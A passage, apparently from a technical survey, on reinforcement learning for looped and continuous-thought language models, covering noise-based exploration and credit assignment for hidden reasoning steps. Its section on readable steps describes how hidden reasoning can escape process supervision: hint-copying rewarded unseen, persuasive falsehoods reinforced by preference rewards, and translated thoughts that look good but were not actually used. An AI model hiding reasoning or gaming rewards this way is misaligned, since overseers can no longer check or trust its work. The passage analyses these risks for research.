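*LoopRPT* (2026) applies a similar idea to predicting the next token of ordinary text. It selects tokens that are hard to predict and rewards each loop by comparing it with a teacher, which is a slowly updated average of the model. Training adds noise to the hidden states to explore alternatives, and the model also learns when to stop looping. For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.2 after one loop, 0.5 after two and 0.52 after three, the second loop should get most of the credit, and the third improves the prediction too little to be worth running.

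Continuous-thought models have a more basic problem, because their hidden steps often involve no randomness. The Soft Thinking method feeds back blended token vectors like those DiffusionGemma sends between passes. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that the same context always produces the same blend, so eight attempts at a problem begin with identical hidden reasoning. GRPO can compare the written answers, but it has no alternative hidden reasoning to compare.

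*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) solves this by adding noise to each vector. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a noisy vector $\tilde h$ drawn around the model's vector $h$ has the log-density

$$\log p(\tilde h\mid h)=-\frac{\lVert\tilde h-h\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The noise makes the attempts differ, and the density replaces the missing token probability. Training can then make the vectors that led to good answers more likely. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) instead uses Gumbel noise, a standard tool for drawing random tokens. It also describes a risk that reasoning will degrade or become repetitive when the model receives blends unlike those it can handle.

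### Steps that a supervisor can read

RLTT doesn't need an external evaluator for the hidden steps, which reduces the compute needed for training but removes an opportunity for oversight. Suppose a model gets the right answer by copying a hint. If it writes out its reasoning, a process reward model can penalise the copying even though the answer is correct. If the copying happens in the loops, the supervisor can judge only the answer, and RLTT rewards the hidden states that produced it.

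Value-based credit has the same weakness even when the text is readable. ForkGRPO gives credit to whatever raises the expected reward. In maths, that is usually sound reasoning. With a reward model trained on human preferences, it could also be a persuasive falsehood, and finer credit would help training reinforce the exact sentence that wrongly raised the reward.

Process rewards can correct this only if a supervisor can read the steps and the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. A supervisor can read a diffusion model's steps once the text is finished, but checking whether they led to the answer requires a record of the order in which the sampler filled in the tokens. A continuous-thought model's steps are unreadable during its hidden phase. Translating the vectors into words and rewarding the translation could teach the model to produce vectors that translate into good steps,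 whether or not it used those steps to reach the answer.

A developer may be able to train with vectors and still get readable reasoning afterwards. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) notes that *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* got its best results when the trained models wrote ordinary tokens at test time. The Mixture of Tokens method also uses blended tokens mainly to widen exploration in training. The model then reasons in ordinary text, which a process reward model can score step by step.
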